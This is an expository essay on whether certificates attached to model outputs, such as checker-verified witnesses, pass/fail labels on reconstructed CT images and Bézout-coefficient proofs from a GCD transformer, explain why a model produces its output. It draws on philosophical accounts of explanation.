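# Do certificates attached to model outputs explain why a model behaves as it does?

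## What a certificate is, and what it means to explain an output

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone who didn't produce the answer check it. A filled-in sudoku is a familiar example. To check one, a person confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and that the grid matches the printed clues. This takes a few minutes and no skill at sudoku. The result of the check is the same whether the solver reasoned cell by cell, guessed and backtracked, or copied the grid from the back of the book.

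Developers of some AI systems attach certificates to their models' outputs. These range from a label that marks a reconstructed medical image as trustworthy or not to a formal proof that a machine can check line by line. Such a certificate gives a reason to accept the output. It is less clear whether it also explains why the model produced that output, because "why" can mean several things here and philosophers disagree about what an explanation is.

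### Certifying algorithms

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust it. A certifying algorithm, as McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define it, returns y together with a certificate w, which they also call a witness. A second and usually much simpler program, the checker, then takes x, y and w and accepts or rejects. (The literature on proofs calls the checker a verifier.)

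Their first example concerns graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some of them. A graph is two-colourable if every node can be painted red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program for this problem returns only "yes" or "no", which gives the user nothing to help confirm the answer. The certifying version returns the colouring with a "yes", and with a "no" it returns an odd cycle, which is a closed path with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate along any path, so going round an odd cycle would require the starting node to be both red and green.

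Five nodes A, B, C, D and E form a ring. The program paints one node, say A, red. It then paints A's neighbours B and E green and records that they got their colour from A. From B it paints C red, and from E it paints D red. Once every node has a colour, the program checks the edges and finds that the edge between C and D has two red ends. It follows its records from each end back to the start, C to B to A and D to E to A. Each path has two edges, and together with the edge between C and D they make a cycle of five. The number of edges in such a cycle is always odd. Two nodes of the same colour are either both an even or both an odd number of steps from the start, so the two paths together have an even number of edges, and the edge joining the two nodes adds one.

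Such a scheme works because of two properties, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the checker does not accept false claims or, if it makes random choices, accepts them only with a small stated probability. In the example, soundness follows from the argument about alternating colours. McConnell and colleagues require a simple proof of soundness, since the user's trust depends on following it. Completeness means that every true claim has a certificate that the checker accepts. In the example, this is the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The user doesn't need this theorem, because anyone who has an odd cycle and sees why it rules out a two-colouring can already be sure of the answer. A sound scheme without completeness would leave some correct answers without a certificate, but it would still not accept wrong ones.

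The practical case for certificates came from a bug. In 1991 LEDA, a widely used library of graph and geometry algorithms, added a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn with no edges crossing. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who led the project, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the code had a mistake. Mehlhorn and Näher then rewrote the program to justify its answer, whether planar or non-planar. The planarity module has 900 lines, and the checkers for its justifications have 130. For another problem in the library, the figures are 280 and 26. Short checkers are easier to get right, and a programmer may even be able to prove one correct.

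Acceptance shows that the output is correct for this one input, but the program may still fail on the next. The user doesn't need access to the program's code. McConnell and colleagues even consider a program that someone has tampered with. If its output and certificate still pass, the user has a correct result and no reason to care about the tampering. This is an output-level check, meaning that its result depends only on the output, the certificate and perhaps the input, not on how the program produced the output and certificate.

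### Three questions about one output

Suppose someone sees the "no" for the ring of five nodes and asks why. They may be asking about acceptability, that is, what makes "no" the right answer, or at least one good enough to rely on. The odd cycle fully answers that question.

They may instead be asking about dependence, or how the program's output would change if the graph changed. An input–output explanation describes this dependence and leaves out the steps between input and output. Or they may be asking about mechanism, or which steps inside the program led to "no". The program above answered "no" because it coloured outwards from A and ran into the edge between C and D. A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal parts and steps that cause an output, tested by changing those parts and steps.

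It is easy to write a program that attaches a valid certificate to an answer it reached for another reason. For example, a program could return "no" whenever the number of nodes is odd, while a separate routine searches the graph for an odd cycle to attach. On the ring of five, this program returns the right answer with a valid certificate, but its "no" depends only on the number of nodes, which has nothing to do with colouring, and the cycle played no part in producing it. On a chain of three nodes, the program again returns "no", the routine finds no cycle, and the checker rejects the answer. The checker is right in both cases, but a user who took the cycle in the first case for the program's reason would be mistaken. Knowing what an output depends on also doesn't establish how the program computes it. Two correct programs return the same answer on every graph, but one may colour nodes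 while the other searches for odd cycles directly.

Nobody writes the steps that a trained neural network follows. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs do well on examples. So one can also ask why training produced these steps when others would have worked. A full description of the steps might not answer that question, much as the anatomy of the eye doesn't explain how eyes evolved.

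### Explanation as what would have been different

To explain something, according to Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, is to show how it would have changed had the conditions been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists derive its strength from Coulomb's law:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. An older account of explanation would stop at the derivation: the field follows by valid argument from a law of nature, so it was to be expected. Woodward points to something else. The formula tells us that doubling the charge doubles the field and that moving twice as far away halves it. The same law tells us what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a circle. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper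 or iron.

Valid derivation alone is not enough for explanation, as an example from Wesley Salmon shows. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. This outcome follows from the generalisation that nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant. But the pills don't explain it, since he would not have become pregnant without them.

For Woodward, the "what if" questions that matter to explanation are about interventions, which are deliberate changes to one thing made to see what happens to another. (He also counts natural processes with the right causal character.) A falling barometer goes with a coming storm but does not explain it, and moving the needle by hand will not bring on a storm. An intervention on X, made to test whether X affects Y, must be the whole reason that X changes. It can affect Y only through X, and it must not coincide with other causes of Y. The generalisation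 in an explanation must still hold under at least some such interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails this test, because putting a different coin in my pocket does not turn it into a dime.

An odd cycle, together with the soundness argument, forms a valid deduction that the graph has no two-colouring, which is roughly what the older account required. It also supports some claims about changes to the graph. If the ring of five sits inside a larger graph, one can add nodes and edges, or delete edges outside the ring, and there will still be no two-colouring. If one deletes an edge of the ring, the certificate no longer settles whether a two-colouring exists, because the larger graph may contain another odd cycle. But these claims are about the graph. They extend to the program only if it would also be right about the altered graphs, and acceptance on one input does not establish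 that. To explain the model's behaviour on Woodward's account, a certificate would have to include, or at least support, claims about what the model itself would do under interventions.

Those interventions could be on the input or on a value inside the model, so Woodward's account can cover both input–output and mechanistic explanations. However, he limits his 1997 argument to explanations of general patterns and defers particular events, where one cause can pre-empt another. A certificate usually concerns a particular event, namely one output.

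### Explanation as mechanism

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) ask more of an explanation than a pattern of dependence. They draw on neurobiology and molecular biology, where explaining a phenomenon usually means describing the mechanism behind it. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from some starting conditions to some end. For example, when one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the binding changes that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. Position, order and timing also matter. If the cells were too far apart, for instance, the molecules would not reach the receptors.

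When a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the arrows, and an arrow for which nobody can name an activity marks a gap. Woodward would count a formula as explanatory if it correctly gave the second cell's voltage for every stimulus to the first. Machamer and colleagues would find the formula useful, but they call a description purely in terms of inputs, outputs and changes of state "artificial and impoverished". They do not claim that all explanations describe mechanisms, and they leave open how far their analysis applies beyond biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for what counts as a mechanism.

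A certificate that met this standard would have to contain the steps that led to the output. A complete record of the program's run would contain them, but McConnell and colleagues reject such a record as a certificate on its own. Checking that the record is genuine is easy, but showing that such a record guarantees a correct output amounts to proving the whole program correct, which certificates were meant to spare the user. They also prove that adding the program's text and a formal proof of its correctness solves this problem. Every deterministic program for which such a proof exists can then certify its outputs with little extra running time. They admit that the construction is impractical, but it shows that a certificate can include a program's internal steps.

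The record of a neural network's run would be a very long list of numbers, and someone would still have to work out which parts do what, which they can get wrong. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, a position paper from a company laboratory, that accounts of a network's internals may be only compelling stories until researchers test them by intervening on the components. An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without matching what the model computed.

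### Explanation by equilibrium

Another accepted kind of explanation deliberately omits the path that led to an outcome. Sober (1983) argued in *Equilibrium explanation* that we can explain an outcome by showing that the system would have reached it from many different starting points. The standard example is R. A. Fisher's argument about why many species have about as many males as females. If a generation of 50 males and 100 females has 300 offspring, the males average six offspring and the females three, because each offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and if their offspring inherit the tendency, it spreads. As males become more common, the advantage shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. A surplus of males sets off the same process in reverse.

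The argument assumes random mating and parents who differ in their mix of sons and daughters, among other conditions listed in Sober's textbook chapter *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* It does not need the population's actual history. Philosophers dispute whether this makes it a non-causal explanation. *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice 2013) argues that many explanations like this one, which treat a trait as the best available solution to some problem, do not accurately represent the causes at work. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* (Potochnik) defends a broadly causal account that accommodates them. Woodward's test gives a mixed result, because intervening on the starting ratio makes no difference to where the population ends up, but intervening on how its members mate might.

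This matters for certificates because some of them prove that an output is the best possible. A matching in a graph is a set of edges in which no two share a node, and the problem is to find a largest one. The certificate labels each node with a number so that every edge either touches a node labelled 1 or joins two nodes with the same label of 2 or higher. A matching can have at most one edge at each node labelled 1, and at most n/2 edges, rounded down, among n nodes that share a higher label. In one of McConnell and colleagues' examples, four nodes have the label 1 and three have the label 2, so no matching has more than 4 + 1 = 5 edges. The program's matching has five, so it is a largest one.

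The marks don't show that the program returned this matching because it is optimal, since they would prove just as much about a matching drawn at random. That claim would be an optimality explanation, which accounts for an output as the best solution to a stated problem, whatever route led to it. Fisher's argument also includes a process that corrects any departure from equal numbers. To meet Sober's standard, a certificate would need a counterpart to that process, some reason to think that the program reaches a best answer from a wide range of starting points. A correctness proof for the algorithm would provide one.

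Even so, an equilibrium explanation covers only what the different routes have in common. A connected two-colourable graph has exactly two colourings, which are the same except that red and green are swapped. Every correct program returns "yes" for such a graph, whatever steps it takes. But whether node A comes out red or green depends on where the program began, so explaining A's colour requires looking at the steps.

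## Pass, warning and fail labels on reconstructed CT images

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much each beam weakens. A program then has to find an image that would produce those readings. Let x be the image's pixel values, d the readings, and A the matrix that turns any image into the readings it would give. A low-dose scan takes fewer or weaker readings, so many different images fit them about equally well.

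Heaton and Wu Fung (2023), in *Explainable AI via learning to optimize*, built a model that reconstructs CT images and returns each one with a set of labels. Each label names a property of the image and reads pass, warning or fail. They offer the model and the labels together as a form of explainable AI. They call a model explainable if an expert in the field can identify its main design elements and see how these lead to the properties expected of its outputs. They call a single output explainable if "its properties can be linked to the model's design and intended use", and trustworthy if it satisfies all its post-conditions.

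Post-conditions are tests from software engineering that run after a function returns, to check that its result is what the rest of the program expects. In the sample code from Heaton and Wu Fung's 2022 preprint, a warning label prints a message and a fail label stops the program before it outputs the image.

Because "trustworthy" is defined here as passing, an image with a set of passes counts as trustworthy whether or not it matches the patient's chest. The definition of an explainable output is looser than the philosophical accounts above, since it doesn't specify what kind of link to the design is enough.

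### A model defined by what it minimises

Programmers usually specify a neural network by its steps: multiply by these numbers, apply this function, repeat. Heaton and Wu Fung instead specify a problem and let the output be its solution. Such a model is a learned optimisation model, because training fills in some terms of the problem. For CT, the problem is to find the image x that minimises

f(Kx), subject to ‖Ax − d‖ ≤ δ and every pixel lying between 0 and 1.

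The two constraints express what the designers already know. The quantity ‖Ax − d‖ is the overall mismatch between the readings that x would give and the actual readings, and δ is a tolerance for noise. Pixel values in this dataset always lie between 0 and 1. The matrix K and the function f come from training and together form a regulariser, a term that favours some images over others when more than one fits the readings.

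The model reaches the solution by repeating one update many times. A toy version with a single unknown number shows how. Suppose that the reading is 3 and that the designers expect x to be small, so they minimise

(x − 3)² + 2|x|.

The first term pulls x towards the reading and the second pulls it towards zero. Each update moves x halfway to 3 and then 0.5 towards zero. x approaches 2 whether it starts from 0 (going to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ...) or from 10 (going to 6, 4, 3, 2.5, ...). The objective is lowest at x = 2, where it equals 1 + 4 = 5. Heaton and Wu Fung give a version of this update for signals with many entries, most of them zero, in which a learned matrix replaces the halfway step.

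The update for CT has more parts. It applies K to the current image and passes the result through a learned step that is meant to lower f. It also computes the readings the image would give and, if they are more than δ from d, moves them to within δ of d. It keeps running totals of the mismatch between the image and these two corrected quantities, uses the totals to adjust the image, and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts f, K and the step sizes so that the resulting images come close to the true ones.

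Repeating an update doesn't always lead anywhere. Heaton and Wu Fung rely on a classic result that guarantees convergence to a solution if the update T has the form

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and Q never moves two points further apart. If T also brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor, there is only one place to end up. The toy update does this, since it at least halves the distance between any two starting values.

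### How an image gets its labels

To produce a label, a program first computes a property value, a nonnegative number that should be small. The CT experiment uses three such values. The first is the distance of the pixels from the allowed range. The second is the relative mismatch with the readings, ‖Ax − d‖/‖d‖. The third is how much the finished image changes when the program applies the model's learned step to it once. An image at a minimum of the regulariser would not change, while a grainy one changes a lot.

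The program then compares the property value with a stored list of values from the training data. It computes the share of the stored values that are no larger than the new one:

share = (number of stored values ≤ new value) / (number of stored values).

Finally, it labels values below a lower threshold as pass, values at or above an upper threshold as fail, and values in between as warning. In the CT experiment, both thresholds are 0.95, so no image gets a warning.

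Suppose the list holds 20 mismatches, running from 0.011 to 0.030 in steps of 0.001. A new image with a mismatch of 0.0285 is at or above 18 of them, so its share is 18/20 = 0.90 and it passes. An image with a mismatch of 0.0295 is at or above 19 of them, so its share is 0.95 and it fails. The two mismatches differ by only 0.001. The threshold between them, 0.029, depends on where the training values happened to fall, not on a judgment about when a mismatch becomes medically dangerous.

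A label of this kind measures how typical an output is, so a poor new image would pass if the training outputs were equally poor, and some excellent new images would fail even if the training outputs were all excellent. The rule alone determines the expected failure rate. If a new value comes from the same source as the stored ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 20 stored values, it fails if it ranks in the top two of 21, which has a 9.5% chance of happening. With 20,000 stored values, the chance is almost exactly 5%.

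Heaton and Wu Fung contrast their labels with documents such as model cards, which report how a model performs across a whole dataset. Each of their labels applies to a single output, and users can act on the label for each image. But the label shows only how that image ranks in a dataset.

### Four methods under the same labels

The images in the experiment come from real chest scans, but the scanner readings are simulated. Each image has 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. The simulated scanner takes 183 readings at each of 30 angles, or 5,490 in all, with 1.5% noise added to each. Heaton and Wu Fung trained on 20,000 images and tested on 2,000.

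They compared the new model with three other methods. U-Net is a neural network that cleans up a rough reconstruction. Total variation minimisation is a classical method that favours images in which neighbouring pixels differ little. F-FPN is an earlier iterative model by Heaton, Wu Fung and two colleagues. PSNR measures how close a reconstruction is to the true image, in decibels, and higher is better.

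| Method | Average PSNR | Fails on pixel range | Fails on mismatch | Fails on learned term | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 27.32 | 5.75% | 96.95% | 3.20% | 533,593 |
| Total variation | 28.52 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.40% | 4 |
| F-FPN | 30.46 | 47.15% | 0.40% | 5.05% | 96,307 |
| New model | 31.73 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.70% | 59,697 |

The new model produces the most accurate images, and Heaton and Wu Fung conclude that its outputs are also the most trustworthy. They present the experiments as illustrations and do not claim to have compared the model with the best available methods.

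The new model's 5.70% on the learned term is 114 images out of 2,000. From the rule alone, we would expect about 100, give or take 10 or so by chance. So the figure shows that the test outputs resemble the training outputs, but it would be much the same whether the model was good or bad.

The zeros come instead from the model's design. The model clips its pixels, so their distance from the allowed range is always zero. Read literally, the formula for the share would fail every one of these images, because all the stored values are also zero and the share is 100%. But Heaton and Wu Fung also say in words that an image fails if it does worse than 95% of the training outputs, and under that wording ties pass. They attribute the zero for mismatch to the constraint they built into the model. For both properties, a pass on one of the model's own images mostly repeats what the design already guarantees.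 It would add information only if something had gone wrong in the run, such as the program stopping its iterations too early.

Of the three neural methods, U-Net fails least often on the learned term and has the lowest PSNR, F-FPN is in the middle on both, and the new model fails most often and has the highest PSNR. The differences in failure rate are small, but the methods that pass more often on this property are not more accurate. U-Net's weakness shows up in the mismatch label instead.

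Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Medical Image Reconstruction with Learning to Optimize*, later made a smaller version of the model with 19,536 parameters, about a third as many as the original. They used a tenth of the training data to set the tolerance δ and the step sizes in advance, then trained simpler learned layers around them. They report the same three failure rates, 0%, 0% and 5.70%, and a PSNR of 31.74. The smaller model saves computation, and it also shows that two models with quite different learned parts can have identical failure rates on the labels.

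### What a label depends on

The table contains failure rates for U-Net because a program can compute these labels for any image, regardless of where it came from. The program needs only the image, the readings, the matrix A, the trained regulariser and the stored values. Heaton and Wu Fung show four reconstructions of one scan. The total variation image fails on the learned term, the U-Net image fails on mismatch, the F-FPN image fails on pixel range, and the new model's image passes all three checks. If U-Net had returned an image identical to the new model's, it would have received the same three passes. Like the odd cycle, these labels check the output and can't show how a program made it.

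Convergence is the only property on the list of possible properties that requires a record of the run, because its label measures how far the last update moved the image. The CT experiment doesn't use this label, which would show only whether the updates had nearly stopped.

The labels also prove less about the image than an odd cycle proves about a graph, because different images can fit the same readings. If a single beam measures the sum of two pixels and the reading is 1, the pixels could be 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1, and the mismatch is zero either way. The experiment has 5,490 readings for 16,384 pixels, so there are at least 10,894 independent ways to alter an image without changing any reading. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes networks that start from an image that fits the readings and add only such alterations. It proves that the result still fits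 whatever the network has learned, so even a badly trained network of this type would produce images with zero mismatch.

Heaton and Wu Fung check several properties because matching the readings isn't enough. In another experiment, a model must recover a signal of 250 numbers from 100 measurements, given that the true signals become sparse (mostly zeros) after a suitable transformation. One candidate signal is sparse after the transformation but contradicts the measurements, and another fits the measurements but isn't sparse, so each fails one label. The model's output passes both labels and is close to the true signal.

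In CT, the learned regulariser f shapes the image and is also used to assess the details that the readings do not determine. The checker therefore lacks the independence it has in a certifying algorithm, and a flaw in f would affect both the image and the label. If training left f insensitive to some false detail, the model could add that detail without triggering a warning or fail label.

### Explaining an image as an optimum

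So far this counts against the labels as explanations, but Heaton and Wu Fung's case rests mainly on the model. They argue that because each output is by definition the solution of a stated problem, its properties can be explained through that problem, which is not possible with a black-box network. A designer can point to the constraint to explain why an image has no pixel above 1 and, within the limits set by the readings, to the regulariser to explain why one region is smooth.

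This is an optimality explanation. The model keeps updating until it reaches the optimum, which gives the explanation a basis that the node labels for the matching lacked. In the toy example, the runs from 0 and 10 both end at 2, and a disturbance along the way would only delay them. This is the correcting process that Sober's account of equilibrium explanation requires.

The problem also supports the "what if" claims that Woodward requires, and these claims are about the model itself. In the toy example, the output is the reading minus 1 whenever the reading is above 1, so a reading of 4 would give 3. If the designers dropped the second term, the model would return the reading unchanged. If they doubled that term's weight, the model would return 1 instead of 2 for the original reading of 3. A person who knows the objective can work all of this out without running the model.

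Heaton and Wu Fung's trading experiment shows the effect of such a change. The task is to profit from price differences among five automated cryptocurrency exchanges that trade three tokens, when the data on the exchanges' holdings contain errors of about 0.2%. One method treats the data as exact and computes the most profitable trade. It predicts an average gain of 11.446 but earns nothing, because the errors make all its trades break the exchanges' rules. The learned model adds a penalty for large trades and learned safety margins. It predicts a gain of 0.665, and 88.2% of its trades go through, for an actual average gain of 0.6785. The objective explains both results well. The first method proposes large trades because its objective has no penalty for them.

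The labels have some success here too. The risk label fails for every trade from the first method and for 3.6% of the learned model's trades. Whether an exchange accepts a trade is a fact outside the model. The risk label can't account for most of the 11.8% of the learned model's trades that didn't go through, but a separate profitability label fails at exactly that rate.

*A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) argues that the usual certificates of optimality are as hard to understand as the solution itself and so "cannot be called an explanation". It proposes instead to count a solution as explainable if it doesn't differ too much from past decisions that people accepted. The pass labels measure something similar. Similarity to past decisions may help someone justify a new one, but it doesn't explain why the program arrived at it. The complaint about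 certificates is weaker for an objective with a few named terms than for a long list of equations, so how far it applies to the CT model depends on how much of the objective people can read.

The CT model's design and convergence guarantee explain its images as optima, with or without the labels. Adding the labels to a U-Net image would not provide this kind of explanation, even if every label were a pass.

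### Convergence and the learned term

The claim that an output is an optimum holds only if the updates converge, and the program stops after a finite number of them. Stopping early does little harm if convergence is fast. If each update multiplies the distance to the solution by at most q, where q is less than 1, the remaining distance is at most q/(1 − q) times the length of the last step. In the toy example q is 0.5, so x is never further from 2 than the length of its last step. With q = 0.999 the remaining distance could be 999 times the last step, so an image that had almost stopped changing might still be far from the solution. A convergence label might not reveal this, because it too compares the image with training runs, which may have stopped just as early.

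Designers can force the update to meet the conditions for convergence, but Heaton and Wu Fung note that the updates of models like theirs often converge without this. In those cases the explanation rests on observed behaviour, not on a theorem. There may also be several optima, and Heaton and Wu Fung explain in a footnote to a 2022 preprint that fixing the starting point then determines which one the model returns. The objective explains why the output is an optimum, but which optimum it is depends on the starting point and the steps, as the colour of node A did in the two-colouring program.

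The learned regulariser, f(Kx), is harder to explain than the constraints, which are short and readable by anyone with some mathematics. It contains nearly all of the model's 59,697 parameters. Saying that an image was chosen because f(Kx) was lowest doesn't explain why f is low for this image and higher for a slightly different one, and no part of the design explains that. A user could investigate f as they would an ordinary neural network, by testing it as a black box with altered images or by looking for the computation inside it.

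Training produces only the learned step, which is supposed to lower some function f, and Heaton and Wu Fung acknowledge in another footnote that the step may not correspond to any function at all. If steps always lead downhill on some surface, no round trip can be downhill all the way, since it would have to end lower than it began. A trained network's steps don't have to meet this condition. They can circle as they move inward, like a leaf in an eddy. Heaton and Wu Fung accept this because the updates still converge and the intuition behind the model still holds.

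The model still works, and we can still explain its output as the equilibrium at which such updates settle. But we can no longer call that image the best by the model's own standard, because the learned part doesn't assign each image a score.

### Failed labels as a diagnosis

Heaton and Wu Fung also advise checking the labels first when a model returns a bad image. Since each property corresponds to a term or constraint in the model, a failed label indicates what kind of error occurred and often which part of the model to repair. Ordinary networks have no equally convenient diagnostic, and knowing that an image "fails on mismatch" is more useful for debugging than knowing that it "looks wrong".

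Total variation gives the best evidence for this. It solves the same kind of problem as the new model, with the same constraints, but uses a simple sum of differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the learned term. Its images tend to show "staircasing", where a smooth change in brightness becomes a series of flat steps. People can see this defect, but it is hard to express as a formula. The labels identify the source of the problem correctly, since a quarter of total variation's images fail on the learned term and none fail on the constraints. Replacing the simple term with the learned one reduces those failures to 5.70%. That drop alone would prove little, because the same learned term is used to produce the images and to judge them. But PSNR, which compares the images with the true ones, also rises by 3.2 decibels.

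A failed label can still point to the wrong cause. Suppose the toy model, which usually takes a reading of about 3 and returns about 2, has one label for the size of x and another for the relative mismatch. If a faulty sensor reports 30, the model returns 29. The size label fails because 29 is far outside the training values. The mismatch label passes easily because the mismatch is 1 in 30, compared with the usual 1 in 3. The labels therefore suggest that the fault lies in the term that keeps x small, which worked as usual, rather than in the comparison with the reading, where the error came in. Increasing the weight on size in response would make the model worse on every normal reading.

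If an image is bad and no label fails, Heaton and Wu Fung conclude that "the model was not designed to handle the instance encountered" and recommend adding the missing knowledge to the objective. This will sometimes be correct, but no label would fail either if the regulariser had a blind spot, or if the false detail lay among the alterations that no reading can detect and looked typical of the training images. *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks* (2024), a later paper on models of this type, is about how well they carry over from training data to new data in general, so it doesn't identify the cause of one bad image either. Because the scheme attributes every bad output to either a failed part or a gap in the design, no pattern of labels could show that the diagnosis was mistaken.

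A designer could test whether a fail label identifies the cause of a defect by repairing the model. They could change the part linked to the label, or add the knowledge that seems to be missing, then run the model again on the same readings and see whether the defect goes away while other images stay as good as before. This would be an intervention on the model, and the modular design makes it much easier than in an ordinary network. None of Heaton and Wu Fung's three experiments starts from a fail label and carries out such a repair.

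## A transformer that proves its greatest common divisors

The labels on CT images rank an output against training data, so passing doesn't show that the image is right. For some problems, a model can attach a certificate that proves its output is correct. One such problem is finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4.

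Two studies trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to compute greatest common divisors. A transformer reads and writes sequences of tokens, which here are digits, signs and separators. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a transformer to write a proof after each answer. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (2023), Charton trained transformers to give only the answer, and then found a rule that predicts their answers, including the wrong ones.

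### A proof made of two numbers

To prove that y is the GCD of x₀ and x₁, the model writes two whole numbers, z₀ and z₁, which may be negative or zero. The checker accepts if

y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁

and y divides both x₀ and x₁. Mathematicians call z₀ and z₁ Bézout coefficients.

For 8 and 12, the coefficients −1 and 1 prove that the GCD is 4, because 12 − 8 = 4 and 4 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 8 and 12 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 4.

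The same argument works for every pair, so the checker never accepts a wrong answer. A claim that the GCD is 6 fails the division check because 6 does not divide 8. A claim that it is 2 passes the division check, but no coefficients can produce 2, because every sum of multiples of 8 and 12 is a multiple of 4.

Every pair has such coefficients, and an extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds them. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Dividing 12 by 8 leaves 4, and dividing 8 by 4 leaves 0, so the GCD is 4. The extended version also tracks how to build each remainder from the original numbers, which here gives 4 = 12 − 8. However many steps this takes, the checker does only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

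A pair of numbers can have more than one set of coefficients. For 8 and 12, 2 and −1 also work, since 16 − 12 = 4.

### Guarantees for every answer and for the average answer

The GCD proof is a single message, but Amit and colleagues define their models for interactive proofs, a broader class of certificates in which the checker can also ask questions. Suppose Ann claims that two colas taste different, and Ben can't tell them apart. Ten times, Ben secretly pours one of them at random and asks her which it is. If the colas taste the same to her, she has to guess, and her chance of being right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers give Ben good reason to believe her, although he has learned nothing about how she tells the colas apart.

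In the general set-up, the model first gives an answer y to an input x. The checker then sends it one or more queries, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects. A checker has soundness error s if, for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover,

Pr[the checker accepts] ≤ s.

A prover is whatever supplies the replies. The bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a copy of the checker's code. For the GCD checker, s is zero.

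Soundness is a property of the checker. Amit and colleagues also define a property of the model, verifiability, which is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer to an input drawn at random from a given distribution. If a model's verifiability is 90% and the checker's soundness error is 1%, at least 89% of the model's answers are correct.

Verifiability is an average, like ordinary test accuracy, and soundness is a worst-case guarantee. A user with a single answer needs the guarantee, because a model that is right 99.8% of the time still gets two answers in a thousand wrong, and the user can't tell which. With a sound checker, the user can rely on any answer that passes. If an answer fails, the user can run the model again or look for a better one.

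The checker receives only the model's messages, so this is an output-level check. It is a short program that people can prove sound, as they can with the proof assistants that check formal mathematics. Much of the related work instead uses a trained model or a person as the checker.

### Learning to write proofs

Every correct GCD has a proof, but a network must learn to produce it. In what Amit and colleagues call Transcript Learning, the network imitates proofs that the checker accepts. For GCDs, the extended Euclidean algorithm generates these proofs. Each training example contains the two inputs, their GCD and the coefficients, and training makes the network more likely to write the correct next token at each step.

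If the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its chance of writing all three is 0.36. Transcript Learning increases this chance for the whole answer and proof. The network's verifiability can be higher than its chance of matching the example, because the checker also accepts other coefficients, such as 2 and −1 for 8 and 12. Amit and colleagues prove that the method reaches high verifiability under certain assumptions, including that the training objective is shaped like a single hill. This is not generally true of neural networks, so the evidence that the method works for them comes from experiments.

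The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, does not need example proofs. The network writes its own answer and proof, and a program runs the checker on them. If the checker accepts, training makes that whole sequence more likely. Rejected attempts change nothing, so the network must already succeed some of the time, and Transcript Learning can get it to that point. Because the feedback depends only on acceptance, training favours any internal steps that lead to accepted proofs, whether or not they resemble Euclid's algorithm.

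Amit and colleagues also tried adding annotations, which are the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm written out before the coefficients. A simple program removes them before the proof reaches the checker, so a proof with mistakes in its annotations can still pass.

The main experiment used a transformer with 6.3 million parameters and numbers from 1 to 10,000, with small numbers more common than large ones. The test set contained 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

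| Training method | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then checker feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The run with checker feedback started from a network that proved less than half of its answers (the paper gives 40% in one place and 48% in another). The run took a month and four days on one graphics processor, while runs with annotations took about 75 minutes each.

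The table also shows that most of the answers the checker rejects are correct. After plain Transcript Learning, 98.8% of answers are correct, but only 60.3% have a valid proof. The checker rejects the other 39.7%. Correct answers without a valid proof make up 38.5% of all answers, or about 97% of those rejected. With annotations, the checker rejects only 4.0% of answers, and about two thirds of those are correct.

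The networks trained with annotations did more than copy Euclid's steps. For 46 and 39, the algorithm needs five divisions, with remainders of 7, 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the annotations stop after three steps, a network that can only carry out the written steps should fail on this pair. Amit and colleagues calculated how often each network would succeed if it had this limit. Every network did better, so each must compute some coefficients in a way that its annotations don't show.

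### Whether the proof could have caused the answer

A transformer of this kind writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on those before it. In Amit and colleagues' sequences, the inputs come first, then the GCD, then any annotations, and finally the coefficients. So if the output is "4" followed by "−1, 1", neither the annotations nor the written proof can have caused the 4, though a user might think that the network worked out the coefficients and got 4 from them.

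Amit and colleagues compare the annotations to a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The comparison fits the coefficients, which the model writes after the annotations. The rise from 60.3% to 96.0% suggests that training on the annotations helps the model find the coefficients. But the model writes the GCD before the annotations, so they can't be a chain of thought for the GCD.

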